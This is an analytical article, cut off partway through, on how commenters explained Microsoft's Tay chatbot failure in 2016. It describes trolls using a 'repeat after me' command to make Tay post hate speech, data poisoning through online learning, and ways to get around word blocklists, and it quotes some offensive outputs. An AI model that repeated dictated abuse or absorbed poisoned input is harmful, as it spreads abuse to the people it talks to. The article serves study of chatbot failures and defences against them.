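# How Hacker News reacted to the failure of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016

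## What happened to Tay, and where Hacker News discussed it

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It began posting racist and abusive messages, and the company withdrew it after about 16 hours. Microsoft, journalists and AI researchers all offered explanations that week. Hacker News is a link-sharing and discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator and read mainly by programmers. Its users presumably offered explanations too.

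### A chatbot for 18-to-24-year-olds

Microsoft gave Tay the persona of a 19-year-old American girl who used slang and emoji. The bot's official website listed its target group as Americans aged 18 to 24 (Snopes, 2016). Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released the bot together, according to Vanian's (2016) launch-day report, *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*. Tay replied to messages, told jokes and captioned photos people sent it. It ran on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe.

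Microsoft called Tay an experiment in "conversational understanding" and told users that the more they chatted with it, the smarter it would get. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) quoted that promise a day later.

That promise was an engineering claim as well as a sales pitch. A chatbot first learns to respond from training data, the text it is given before release. Its makers may also let it keep learning from conversations with users, which is called online learning. A well-known weakness of online learning is that users can deliberately feed the system bad examples to change its later output, which engineers call data poisoning. Microsoft released few details of Tay's design, so outsiders had to guess from its tweets how much it was learning. Many of the offensive posts were text that users had told Tay to repeat, using its so-called "repeat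 after me" function, and outsiders do not know whether Microsoft built that behaviour in or Tay learned it.

Developers can guard against such trouble in at least two ways. They can add an output filter, which blocks or replaces a reply before the bot posts it. Tay had something close to this for a few subjects. For example, it gave safe, canned answers to questions about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. Developers can also use adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave before release, as a hostile user would.

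Microsoft had some grounds for confidence because it already ran a similar bot, XiaoIce, in China. According to Fortune (2016), XiaoIce was chatting with 15 million of its 40 million followers on the social network Weibo. Peter Lee, the Microsoft research executive who wrote the company's apology for Tay, said XiaoIce's success had made Microsoft curious whether such a bot would be as captivating in "a radically different cultural environment". But XiaoIce had learned its language from users of a heavily censored web, where, according to Fortune, local watchdogs would probably have shut down the sort of trolling that Tay met. XiaoIce's record in China was therefore weak evidence of how Tay would fare on Twitter.

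### From launch to accidental return

Tay tweeted for about 16 hours, starting with a stretched-out "hello world" and ending with a cheerful goodnight. It sent more than 96,000 tweets in that time, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). That is about 100 a minute, far more than a few staff members could have read before they were posted. Tay quickly gained over 50,000 Twitter followers, MIT Technology Review reported.

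Tay began posting offensive messages on its first day. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, described racist and sexist replies to users' questions, including one that denied the Holocaust. Tay also posted sexual tweets. Its output as a whole ranged "from fun novelty to full Nazi", as New America put it. It is hard to establish how much was offensive, because Microsoft was deleting offensive tweets while Tay was still running, and much of what circulated afterwards was screenshots, which people take of things that shock them.

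Staff may have intervened in other ways. The internet culture site Know Your Meme relays a report that Microsoft altered the bot's learning during the day. Journalists noticed that Tay was giving different people almost identical replies in favour of gender equality, and some suspected that employees had written them. A small protest campaign under the hashtag #JusticeForTay accused Microsoft of censoring its bot.

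After the withdrawal, Microsoft told the press that Tay was "a machine learning project, designed for human engagement", and that some of its responses were inappropriate. In a fuller apology on 25 March, Lee said the company was "deeply sorry", blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, and promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

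Five days later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. The bot posted a few remarks about drugs, then got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest". According to Know Your Meme, it sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times the average rate of the first day. Each looping tweet mentioned Tay's own account name, so it also appeared in the feeds of Tay's more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took the bot down again and made the account private. It never re-released Tay, and in December 2016 it released a successor called Zo.

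### How a Hacker News thread takes shape

When a user submits a link or a question to Hacker News, the site creates a page, called a thread, where others can comment. Readers vote for the submissions they like, and those votes make up a submission's points. The site ranks the front page by dividing each submission's points by a power of its age, so a new story can rank above an older one with more votes. For example, a story with 40 points after two hours will normally rank above one with 60 points after a day.

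Besides voting, users can flag a story, which pushes it down, and moderators can step in. Hacker News's index of lists includes a pool of links that get a second chance at the front page and another of overlooked links that their submitters may post again.

Most Hacker News submissions get few points. A Python course called *Curso-lenguaje-python* includes a table of submissions from 2015 and 2016 with their scores. Of the first 139, more than half have fewer than ten points and only 21 have a hundred or more. The highest score among them, 755, went to the text of the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement. All 139 have at least one comment, so the table probably leaves out submissions that nobody commented on, and the true share of low-scoring submissions is likely to be higher. One link from the day of Tay's launch, about a malicious module on the code-sharing service npm, got five points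 and a single comment. A big news story can easily get few points under one link and many under another an hour later, so a low score is poor evidence that readers did not care about the subject.

Users also vote on individual comments. Replies appear beneath the comment they answer, and comments with more upvotes tend to rise, though newer ones get a boost. Established users can also downvote a comment, which fades its text towards grey. Only a comment's author can see its score, so someone reading an old thread can tell which comment ranked highest but not by how many votes.

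A Hacker News thread records what some people said, in an order that reflects what some voters rewarded. It shows little about readers who agreed silently and nothing about the many developers who never open the site. Voters also don't reward comments for being typical. Y Combinator's (2017) list of its favourite Hacker News comments from March of that year included one by someone who helped write *The Unix-Haters Handbook*, in a thread about that book, and another by the son of a turbine's inventor. Those comments are worth reading because almost nobody else could have written them. The top comment on a story about Tay might have come from someone who built chatbots for a living, or from someone with a good joke, so it wouldn't be a sample of what programmers believed.

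### The threads on Tay

Searches for Hacker News threads on Tay's launch, withdrawal, apology and return found none from March 2016. The only comments on Tay they found were a joke from 2018 and one reply to it. Most of the site's reaction is therefore missing, and these two comments are not enough to show what Hacker News thought of Tay at the time.

In May 2018 the user alnis submitted a post from Microsoft's blog, *Microsoft acquires Semantic Machines, advancing the state of conversational AI*, which earned 8 points. The discussion consisted of two comments: siruncledrew's joke, "Tay 2: Untaymable", and godelmachine's reply calling it a good one. The pun only works for readers who remembered Tay two years later as a bot its makers could not control, so siruncledrew evidently expected some readers to remember. siruncledrew didn't say why Tay failed or blame anyone for it.

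A second thread dates from June 2026, when someone submitted Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* under the title "Tay AI Chatbot". The thread seems to have had one point and one comment when an outside site copied it. The copy includes the Wikipedia article but not the comment.

For March 2016 itself there is only indirect evidence. Hacker Newsletter's *Issue #293* (2016), an independent weekly selection of links from the site, came out on 25 March, the day of Microsoft's apology. Its nearly sixty items include the death of the former Intel chief Andy Grove, the iPhone SE and a question-and-answer session with Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, but nothing about Tay. This is very weak evidence that Hacker News ignored the story, because the newsletter is hand-picked and must leave out many busy threads in any week.

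The following week's selection, Hacker Newsletter's *Issue #294* (2016), includes a thread on the Microsoft Bot Framework, a set of tools for building chatbots. Microsoft had set out its plans for bots within hours of Tay's accidental return, so the thread is a likely place to find remarks about Tay. The newsletter lists titles and links but not comments.

The missing threads may well still exist. Hacker News keeps a daily list of front-page submissions, and the lists for 23 to 31 March 2016 would show whether The Verge's report, Lee's apology or any other story about Tay reached the front page. For now, the detailed explanations of the failure come from Microsoft, journalists, and individual programmers and researchers, all speaking only for themselves.

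## Were hostile users or Microsoft to blame?

Some people blamed Tay's failure on the users who set out to corrupt the bot, while others blamed Microsoft for releasing a bot that strangers could corrupt so easily. Because the Hacker News threads are missing, this section relies on blogs, press articles, Microsoft's statements, and comments on Slashdot, an older technology news site with many programmers among its readers, and Product Hunt, where people post new products for discussion.

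### The case against the users

Peter Lee made the fullest case against the users in Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that some 40 million people in China were already using the company's XiaoIce chatbot. Before releasing Tay, Microsoft's staff built filters, ran studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested the bot. Once they were comfortable with the results, they opened it to a mass audience on Twitter, where "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee said the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had missed this one.

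Lee accepted some blame, writing that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". But he admitted only to missing one hole in an otherwise careful job. He also argued that nobody can predict every misuse of an AI system without learning from mistakes, and that such systems improve through contact with many people, often in public. If he was right, the research can't be done without an occasional failure like Tay's.

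Some outsiders went further than Microsoft in blaming users. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* said Tay's racism was "not a product of Microsoft or of Tay itself", because the bot was only software trying to learn how people talk, and racists had exploited its ignorance. A personal blog post, Rapid Groove's *Have a Nice Tay* (2016), said more gently that Tay "fell in with the wrong crowd". One of the first comments under Slashdot's *Microsoft's 'Teen Girl' AI Experiment Becomes a 'Neo-Nazi Sex Robot'* asked whether 4chan, a message board whose anonymous users are known for pranks, was behind it. Another commenter claimed to have seen the 4chan posts and compared getting Tay to say offensive things to making a calculator spell a rude word.

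A crowd of hostile users certainly targeted Tay. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced it to /pol/, a 4chan board whose users enjoy provoking anyone mainstream or politically correct. Its first thread about Tay began at 11 a.m. on launch day. The blogger found that the board's users trolled Tay enthusiastically but "essentially at random" and showed no sign of knowing how it worked internally. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, also doubted that the "coordinated effort" Microsoft complained of had been coordinated.

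The people on /pol/ were loosely coordinated, since they shared a target and a place to talk about it. Lee's phrase suggests a group with a plan that found a weakness careful testers could easily miss. The difference matters because if bored strangers found the weakness by typing whatever came into their heads, testers could have found it the same way.

Lee "did not elaborate" on what the weakness was, as Fortune noted. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer thought it was the "repeat after me" function. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, he reported going through tens of thousands of tweets and finding that users had dictated almost all the objectionable ones. Durusau (2016), in *“Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?*, raised the possibility that the weakness was Tay's failure to understand anything. Neither explanation helps Lee much, because a tester who typed "repeat after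 me" and then a slur would have found the first weakness within a minute, and every chatbot of 2016 had the second.

The attackers were probably less sinister than Lee's account implies. Prospect guessed that most had no political cause and compared them to people who teach someone else's parrot to swear. If so, their messages would be just as unpleasant to read but much easier to predict.

### What Microsoft could have known

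Many people immediately said that Microsoft should have expected hostile users. The designer Caroline Sinders, in an essay of 24 March that the AI Incident Database has reposted, called it a "gross oversight" to assume that users would be polite, "especially on Twitter". Sinders thought that letting those users train the bot made the mistake worse. New America later took up Sinders's argument that a bot people can teach to be racist has a design flaw. The game developer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, also blamed the designers. Ingram reported Quinn's view that engineers have failed if they do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) said the abuse "should surprise nobody at Microsoft".

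Commenters on Slashdot were ruder. One called the outcome "pretty much inevitable" for a bot that learns from strangers who know it is learning. Several treated Microsoft as a negligent parent. One said the company should have been correcting its child along the way. Another said it had sent a four-year-old into a seedy bar and then acted surprised at the language, and that the only interesting question was how long the corruption had taken.

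Someone on the same site offered Cleverbot as a counterexample, saying that this older web chatbot, which also learns from its users, had turned out "quite different" (the commenter wrongly credited it to Google). Another user then tried Cleverbot and could not tell, they wrote, whether it was into sadomasochism or had mistaken them for Donald Trump. Still, Cleverbot had talked to the public for years without causing a scandal, so learning from strangers does not always end as it did with Tay. But Cleverbot talks to users one at a time on its own website, while Tay launched on Twitter with Microsoft's publicity behind it. A prankster who corrupted Cleverbot would have had a much smaller audience.

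All these critics were writing after the event, when it is easy to call a failure inevitable. Evidence from before March 2016 is stronger, and there is a fair amount of it. In 2015 pranksters tricked a Coca-Cola Twitter bot into posting passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, a precedent that Ingram raised the day after Tay's launch. IBM had a milder problem with its question-answering system Watson, which began to swear after a researcher fed it Urban Dictionary, a user-written dictionary of slang. According to The Washington Post (2016), the team had to remove the dictionary. Nobody had attacked Watson, so its case shows only that a system will pick up foul language from the text it is given. The Coca-Cola prank is closer to Tay's case because people set out to embarrass a large company through its own bot.

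The closest precedent is *Bot or Not?*, a small web game that Anthony Garvan released in 2014. Players chatted with a partner and guessed whether it was a person or a program, and the program reused lines that earlier players had typed. Like Tay, it turned racist. After Microsoft withdrew Tay, Garvan accused the company, and machine-learning researchers generally, of forgetting that data comes from "the deeply flawed world we live in", in a passage quoted by the blog Ftrain. His experience shows that one developer with few resources could discover the problem, but not that Microsoft had discovered it. Its engineers may never have heard of the game.

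Motherboard, Vice's technology site, interviewed several makers of Twitter bots that week. They criticised Microsoft for neglecting precautions that hobbyists already took, such as blocking slurs.

The best evidence is Tay's canned answers about Eric Garner, which show that somebody at Microsoft had foreseen that users would bring up race and that Tay might answer badly. That supports Lee's claim to have prepared for abuse, but it also makes the team's surprise harder to believe. The team seems to have planned for users who asked awkward questions, but not for users who told Tay what to say. Its preparations also didn't stop Tay from denying the Holocaust, an obvious subject for people trying to make a bot offensive.

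In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Marty Wolf, Keith Miller and Frances Grodzinsky (2017) turned this kind of criticism into a general argument about learning software, meaning programs that change in response to their interactions. They argued that when such a program deals directly with the public, its developers carry a greater burden of care than ordinary software developers. The maker of a spreadsheet can test roughly the product that customers will use, but users of learning software may keep changing it after testing ends.

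Microsoft controlled whether to release Tay, where, and with which functions. A defender of the company could reply that developers have less control over software that users keep changing, and that people are not usually to blame for what they cannot control. But Microsoft only had to predict that some people on Twitter would try to make a corporate chatbot say vile things, not what any particular tweet would say, and Coca-Cola's experience the year before had shown that people would try.

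The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity wrote in *TayAndYou* that the bot "was toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". If so, the trolls matter much less, and the fault lies with whoever chose and checked its training data. How much of the failure this explains depends on how much Tay learned after its release, but it doesn't excuse Microsoft either way.

Someone who dictates Holocaust denial to a chatbot has done something wrong, however badly the chatbot is built. But Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, noted that the media had paid far more attention to the people who talked to Tay than to the people who designed it. That emphasis seems mistaken, because Microsoft had no way to make Twitter's users kinder but could have removed a function that let them dictate what Tay said. Microsoft is therefore mostly responsible for the failure.

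### Was XiaoIce a fair comparison?

Outsiders could examine Lee's appeal to XiaoIce better than the rest of his defence, because XiaoIce had a public record and he gave no details of the filters, studies and stress tests.

Lee said that 40 million people used XiaoIce, but Fortune reported that it had 40 million followers, of whom only 15 million were chatting with it. Even the smaller number is far larger than Tay's audience, so if a large volume of conversation were enough to reveal a chatbot's weaknesses, XiaoIce's should have come to light.

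But those conversations were different. A Santa Clara University comparison of the two bots described people who turned to XiaoIce after a broken heart or a lost job, and who often told it that they loved it. Some used it to convince their parents that they were in a relationship. People like that want a chatbot to stay pleasant and have no reason to look for ways to make it say something monstrous, so millions of them can talk to it for years without finding any.

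The journalist Peter Bright, quoted by Santa Clara University, pointed to XiaoIce's very different environment. He offered this as a tempting intuition and supposed that researchers were still looking for the real cause. Motherboard, less cautious, wrote that Lee seemed to have completely missed that Twitter is often a hub for abusive language, and that XiaoIce had never faced the kind of abuse that Tay did.

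Lee was curious how Tay would do in the United States because the culture was different, but that difference was also a reason not to rely on XiaoIce's record when deciding whether Tay was safe to release. XiaoIce was a fair test of whether Microsoft could build a chatbot that people enjoyed, but it was almost worthless as a test of what happens when users turn hostile. The Coca-Cola bot, though a much simpler program, would have been a better guide to that.

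### Mockery, sympathy and objections to the shutdown

People mocked Tay's marketing before anything had gone wrong. Microsoft had tried to sound young by advertising Tay as its "AI fam from the internet that's got zero chill". Scherer had to look up "fam" and "zero chill" in Urban Dictionary. On Product Hunt, one commenter warned that a company with that line on its landing page probably wouldn't appeal to the crowd it wanted. Andreas Mitschke replied that Microsoft was not "internetz enough", and Jince Kuruvilla was thankful that the "about" page didn't try as hard as the homepage. When a later commenter posted the news that Tay had turned into a Nazi, the user ~joe blamed the public, if only as a joke, by replying "this is why we can't have nice things".

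Much of the humour on Slashdot was about Microsoft's other products. One commenter thought a neo-Nazi sex robot had better sales potential than Windows Mobile, the company's struggling phone software. Another promised to quote "Hitler did nothing wrong" as Microsoft's own words whenever anybody called it a decent company. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a similar point seriously. In Stanford CIS's *It’s Your Fault Microsoft’s Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk*, he called it unfortunate that Microsoft had released the bot under its own brand name, with replies that seemed to come from Tay rather than from the people it had learned them from.

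Fewer commenters sympathised with the engineers, and those who did usually added a criticism. Ftrain granted that a tiny part of a big organisation had done "a possibly interesting thing", but said it had been hoping for a publicity triumph. One commenter on Product Hunt respected the attempt. Rapid Groove credited Microsoft for trying the experiment and for ending it. Smerity called it badly executed marketing, not an experiment in any interesting sense.

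Prospect made the most ambitious defence of the release. It quoted a Microsoft engineer who had called Tay as much a social and cultural experiment as a technical one, and argued that as such an experiment the bot "succeeded even as she failed", because of what it revealed about the people it attracted. Prospect wanted Microsoft to put Tay back online. This is a reasonable case for studying trolls, but such a study would not need a bot whose posts everyone on Twitter could see.

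Others objected to the shutdown for different reasons. A Slashdot comment headed "leave it" earned a score of five, the highest the site gives. The commenter called removing Tay a "weak move" and wanted to see whether the bot would learn not to be racist. Someone replied that Tay was "some kind of Internet soup, not a sentient being". The reply is fair, since Tay could hardly have become less racist while the same users kept sending it racist messages.

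The Next Web quoted one Twitter user who accused the "SJWs" at Microsoft of "lobotomizing" Tay. (SJW is short for "social justice warrior", a mocking name for a progressive activist.) Other users it quoted wanted the deleted tweets to stay up as a warning about AI. They had a better case, because the deletions made it harder for outsiders to check what Tay had posted and why. Microsoft could have met that objection by publishing an archive. Keeping the bot running, however, would have let it go on insulting people like Quinn who had never agreed to take part.

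## Did Tay learn from the people who attacked it?

Tay probably didn't learn much from the people who attacked it, based on the evidence available to outsiders. Users seem to have dictated most of the worst tweets word for word, and at least one of Tay's other replies copied a tweet from before its launch. The usual technical explanation of Tay's failure is naive online learning, in which the bot updated itself from whatever strangers sent it, without checking any of it, and so came to talk like them. But the published accounts don't show that abuse from one user changed what Tay said to another.

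### Dictation, old data and new data

There are three ways a bot like Tay could end up posting something vile, and they often got mixed up in the coverage.

With dictation, a user tells the bot to repeat a sentence and the bot posts it. The bot only needs a rule that recognises the words "repeat after me" and returns whatever follows them. It doesn't have to store anything, so the next person who asks it about music gets the same answer as before.

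A bot can also reproduce offensive material that was already in its training data. Microsoft trained Tay on anonymised public data and on lines written by professional comedians, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). The Mary Sue's *Microsoft’s Youth-Focused Chatbot Learned Racism From the Internet* reported that Microsoft said on Tay's website that its team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" the public data. If the cleaning missed offensive material, a user could prompt Tay to repeat it with the right question, without teaching Tay anything.

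Online learning, by contrast, changes what the bot says to other people. To learn this way, Tay would have had to keep the abuse it received and use it in later replies to users who had not sent it. Only online learning would fit the popular story that Twitter corrupted an innocent bot.

Tay could also have combined dictation and online learning by saving the sentences it repeated and using them again. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* gave this account, reporting that trolls used the "repeat after me" game to teach Tay hate speech until it began to "regurgitate" it unprompted.

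### An invented example

To see why the difference matters, suppose a bot answers people by picking at random from 1,000 stored replies, 5 of which are offensive. About 0.5% of its answers will be offensive.

Now suppose attackers send the bot 500 offensive messages, and it adds them all to its store. Of its 1,500 replies, 505 are now offensive, so about 34% of its answers to everybody will be offensive. If the attackers had only dictated those 500 messages for the bot to repeat, it would have posted 500 offensive tweets, but its store would be unchanged. Anyone else who talked to it would still get an offensive answer 0.5% of the time.

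A real chatbot tries to pick a reply that suits the question, so certain questions make an offensive reply more likely. Suppose 10 of the original 1,000 replies mention Hitler, including the 5 offensive ones. Someone who asks about Hitler might then get an offensive answer half the time, even though the bot has learned nothing since its release. A crowd that keeps asking about Hitler will make such a bot seem to be growing more offensive.

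Tay also posted so much that even a very low rate of offensive tweets would have been embarrassing. If a constant 0.1% of its 96,000 tweets had been offensive, it would still have posted 96 offensive tweets. Evidence of learning would therefore be a rise in the rate of offensive replies to people asking ordinary questions, rather than a large number of shocking tweets.

### The case that Tay learned

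The best evidence that Tay learned comes from Microsoft. On launch day, one of Tay's developers told BuzzFeed, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets", a remark Walker quoted. Walker concluded that Tay not only repeated racist remarks on command but also drew on them when it answered other people. In its first statement after the trouble began, printed by JTA, Microsoft also attributed the bad replies to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Soon afterwards, in a statement reported in DW's *A racist machine* (2016), the company complained instead that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like users telling Tay what to repeat.

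These remarks show that Microsoft meant Tay to learn from its users, but not how quickly, or whether what it learned from one person would affect its replies to others. The developer was talking about how Tay would speak "to you", and Microsoft, in the description Ftrain quoted, promised an experience "more personalized for you". A bot could do that by remembering each user separately. Microsoft could also have collected conversations to retrain Tay later, in which case the abuse would probably not have affected its replies during the 16 hours it was running.

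Others stated as fact that Tay had learned from its attackers. Scherer gave the clearest account, in which Tay at first only repeated what trolls said to it but "before too long" was saying inappropriate things without being goaded. Scherer cited no sequence of tweets to show the change. Later in the same article, Scherer pointed out that it may be hard to find out where an AI system learned something, which is also a good reason to doubt this account. IEEE Spectrum reported three years later that Tay had "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, and gave one example, a reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais.

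Ftrain gave a more detailed account, in which Tay added bits of people's messages to a database of stock phrases, rearranged them, and later repeated them to others, much like the bot in the invented example. But Ftrain's own chat with Tay is poor evidence for this. Asked which database it used, Tay answered that talking with humans was its only way to learn. Asked whether the database was SQL Server, a Microsoft product, it replied "it is pretty addicting?" *Tay*, from Harvard's D3, said only that Microsoft had "likely" added users' tweets to the text the bot trained on.

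Part of the disagreement is about which words apply to Tay. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) objected to people using "AI", "learning" and "smarter" to describe Tay, but accepted that Microsoft had designed it to incorporate text from its users. An anonymous commenter on the blog Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft, similarly insisted that Tay was a search engine and not AI, and that blaming it made as much sense as blaming Google for an offensive result after a "googlebomb".

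In a googlebomb, though, people plant links across the web so that a search engine returns the page they want. This works because the search engine takes in new material from strangers and uses it to answer everyone else. If Tay worked like that, attackers could have poisoned it, whether or not the process counts as learning. The comment is also unverified, so it is weak evidence for either side.

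### The case that it didn't

The most careful investigation by an outsider was a series of posts by Russell Thomas on Exploring Possibility Space. Thomas, whom flyingpenguin identified as a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, was following up Davi Ottenheimer's work on the dictated tweets.

According to Thomas's reconstruction, users of 4chan's /pol/ board had already been trolling Tay for hours without poisoning it when a Twitter user stumbled on the "repeat after me" command at about 4.50 p.m. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with proof that the trick worked. If that is right, Tay's behaviour could have become much worse in the late afternoon simply because people had found the command. To someone who saw only the tweets, Tay would have looked much like a bot that had spent the day learning from racists.

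Thomas also believed at first that Tay had learned. Thomas originally wrote that dictated text went into Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse and remix it, and that further trolling reinforced it. Later the same day, Thomas added, "I now think that the previous paragraph is wrong." After some searching, Thomas had found no evidence that Tay used the dictated text again. Tay seemed to repeat the words once, and trolls then spread them through retweets and screenshots.

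This correction deserves more weight than most of the press reports, because Thomas had looked for evidence of learning and had already made the claim publicly. But Microsoft was deleting tweets, so Thomas could search only those that were left, and not finding reuse there doesn't prove there was none.

Thomas argued that the "repeat after me" command was probably a rule that engineers had written for their own use and forgotten to remove, because a chatbot that had learned to make conversation would not also be good at obeying orders. A reader then pointed out that chatroom bots of the late 1990s had a similar feature and ran on AIML, a markup language for writing chatbot rules. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas reported finding a "repeat after me" rule in ALICE, a free library of AIML rules, and concluded that Tay used ALICE or something like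 it.

The match makes a built-in rule more likely, but calling it a "smoking gun" is too strong. Two teams could easily write the same simple rule, and Thomas acknowledged having no access to Tay's code. Wikipedia still treated the feature's origin as unknown in June 2026.

Dictation can't account for everything, since The Verge found that some of the weirder tweets were unprompted. Stephen Merity offered an explanation for those on Smerity. He showed that a reply people had admired for its wit duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, before Tay was released, so Tay can't have picked it up from its attackers. Merity thought that most of the replies that drew attention, whether clever or offensive, would turn out to be near-exact repeats of old text, and that it was "entirely possible" that Tay did no online learning at all.

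Merity compared Tay to an experimental Google chatbot trained on film and television subtitles. When someone asked it what was immoral, it answered "the fact that you have a child". Journalists treated such answers as significant, but Merity thought the program was only producing scraps of film dialogue. Google had not exposed it to Twitter or to trolls, so a chatbot can give such answers without anyone attacking it.

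Merity's example is solid evidence about one duplicated reply, but Merity did not publish a count to support the claim about most of the others. Merity also guessed at the kind of model Microsoft had used, because the company had given no details. And a bot could copy old tweets while learning from new ones. Still, Merity traced one reply to a source from before the launch, while the people who said that Tay had learned its racism on Twitter did not trace any reply to an earlier message from a troll.

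### What the Ricky Gervais reply proves

A user asked Tay whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The user had not asked it to repeat anything. Thomas was suspicious of most of the circulating screenshots, because trolls had chosen them and could have left out the command to repeat. But Thomas accepted this exchange as genuine after finding it in Google's cached copy of the Twitter thread.

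IEEE Spectrum treated the reply as language that Tay had absorbed from trolls. But TheWrap's *Microsoft’s ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Twitter Bot Tay Turns Nazi, Is Shut Down* identified the line about Hitler inventing atheism as an old internet joke that Tay had "picked up somewhere", and The Mary Sue called it a standard jibe against atheists. If the joke was already going round before March 2016, it could easily have been in the public data that Microsoft collected.

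Thomas thought that Tay had put the sentence together itself from words that often appear near one another. He suggested that if someone had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have followed the same pattern and answered that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. He thought people would hardly have noticed that answer.

So Tay may have copied the line whole from an old tweet, assembled it from pieces of old text, or taken it from something a troll had sent that morning. The tweet shows that Tay could say offensive things without a user dictating them, but we can't tell from it when Tay picked them up, because it would look the same in each case.

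Tay's denial of the Holocaust is even weaker evidence of learning. Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, the bot replied "It was made up", with an emoji of clapping hands. The same reply would be harmless if the question were about a film plot or a celebrity rumour, so a bot that did not understand the question could have given it without ever having seen Holocaust denial.

### Bots that did learn from abuse

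Online learning can still be unsafe. The Washington Post reported that players of Anthony Garvan's game *Bot or Not?* did teach its bot racism after the game became popular on Reddit.

Hacker News user bitshepard described their own chatbot in a comment that Thomas copied into Exploring Possibility Space on 26 March 2016. The bot "went casually racist" a day or two after bitshepard switched it on. Using the logs, bitshepard traced its anti-Asian racism to one particularly vitriolic person, then left the bot running to see whether it would recover. After a few months and a lot more conversation, it was much less racist, though it still said something racist from time to time.

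The same would happen in the invented example. If ordinary users added 8,600 harmless replies to the poisoned store, the 505 offensive ones would fall from about 34% of the total to 5%, but would still turn up occasionally. Thomas used bitshepard's story to show that persistent trolling can poison a chatbot, but maintained that it was not the main cause of Tay's worst tweets.

### The missing records

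bitshepard could find the cause by reading the logs, and Microsoft could presumably do the same for Tay. The most useful records would be a complete, timed log of the messages Tay received and the replies it sent, including those it sent on Kik and GroupMe and the tweets that Microsoft deleted. Researchers would also need the training data as it stood at launch.

With those, they could set aside the dictated tweets and look for the source of each remaining offensive reply. If the wording was in the launch data, Tay had it before any troll arrived. If it appeared only in messages that other users had sent Tay earlier that day, Tay had learned it from them. Where Tay had composed a sentence itself, they could ask saved copies of the bot from launch and from the end of the day the same question many times and compare the answers. A record of when Microsoft updated the bot would also help, because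 if nothing changed in those 16 hours, there was no online learning.

Microsoft does not appear to have published any of these records.

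## What lessons did commenters draw about releasing AI?

Most remedies people proposed in 2016 involved checking Tay's posts before they went out, or limiting whom it talked to and learned from. These proposals come from journalists, developers and students rather than from the missing Hacker News threads. Hacker News users did bring up Tay in 2023, when another Microsoft chatbot misbehaved.

### Word lists and moderators

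Azeem Azhar, who writes the technology newsletter Exponential View, suggested some of the simplest precautions: a blacklist of terms, a narrower range of replies, and manual moderation for the first few days. Ingram quoted these proposals the day after the launch. In MIT Technology Review, Azhar suggested that a bot could refuse to use certain words or fall back on a canned reply.

These precautions apply to what the bot posts, so they can work whether a user dictated the offensive words or Tay got them elsewhere. Microsoft could have adopted them without knowing why Tay was misbehaving.

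Built In's *How To Filter Microsoft’s Hitler-Loving AI* explained how to build such a list. An entry for Hitler, for example, should also cover "adolf" and the misspelling "hitlr". The article expressed surprise that Microsoft had not blocked even the most common swear word, and claimed that a simple filter and a human moderator could have prevented the whole disaster.

A blocklist of offensive words would have stopped the reply about Ricky Gervais, which named Hitler, and probably many of the dictated tweets. But users can get round a blocklist by swapping a letter for a digit, and developers can add the new spelling only after someone has thought of it. The list would also have missed Tay's denial of the Holocaust, because "It was made up" contains no offensive word. To catch that reply, a filter would have to check the question too, but blocking every answer to a question about the Holocaust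 would also turn away a pupil who wanted help with homework.

As an invented example, suppose again that 96 of Tay's 96,000 tweets were offensive, and that a filter caught 80% of those but also blocked 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 77 offensive tweets and about 959 harmless ones, or roughly 12 harmless tweets for each offensive one. That seems acceptable for a bot whose main job was to joke with young people. But the 19 offensive tweets it missed would still be enough to embarrass Microsoft, so there is good reason to have moderators as well.

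Moderating Tay would have been expensive but possible. A moderator who spent five seconds on each tweet could check 12 a minute, so at Tay's rate of about 100 a minute, Microsoft would have needed nine moderators on each shift. A gradual release would have made human review much easier, because one moderator per shift could have just kept up if Tay had answered only a tenth as many messages.

A small release would also have let Microsoft choose the first users. One student writing for Harvard's D3 preferred "a small, productive crowd over a large, destructive one", even if Tay had less conversation to learn from. But a friendly crowd may never find the weaknesses, as Microsoft's experience with XiaoIce suggests, so a small release needs some people whose job is to attack the bot.

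### Cleaner data and fewer teachers

Stephen Merity argued on Smerity that most of Tay's striking replies were near-copies of old text. If he was right, Microsoft could have prevented many of them by deleting more offensive text from its training data. But this wouldn't have stopped users from dictating replies to Tay, and sensible filtering would still have left in ordinary phrases such as "It was made up".

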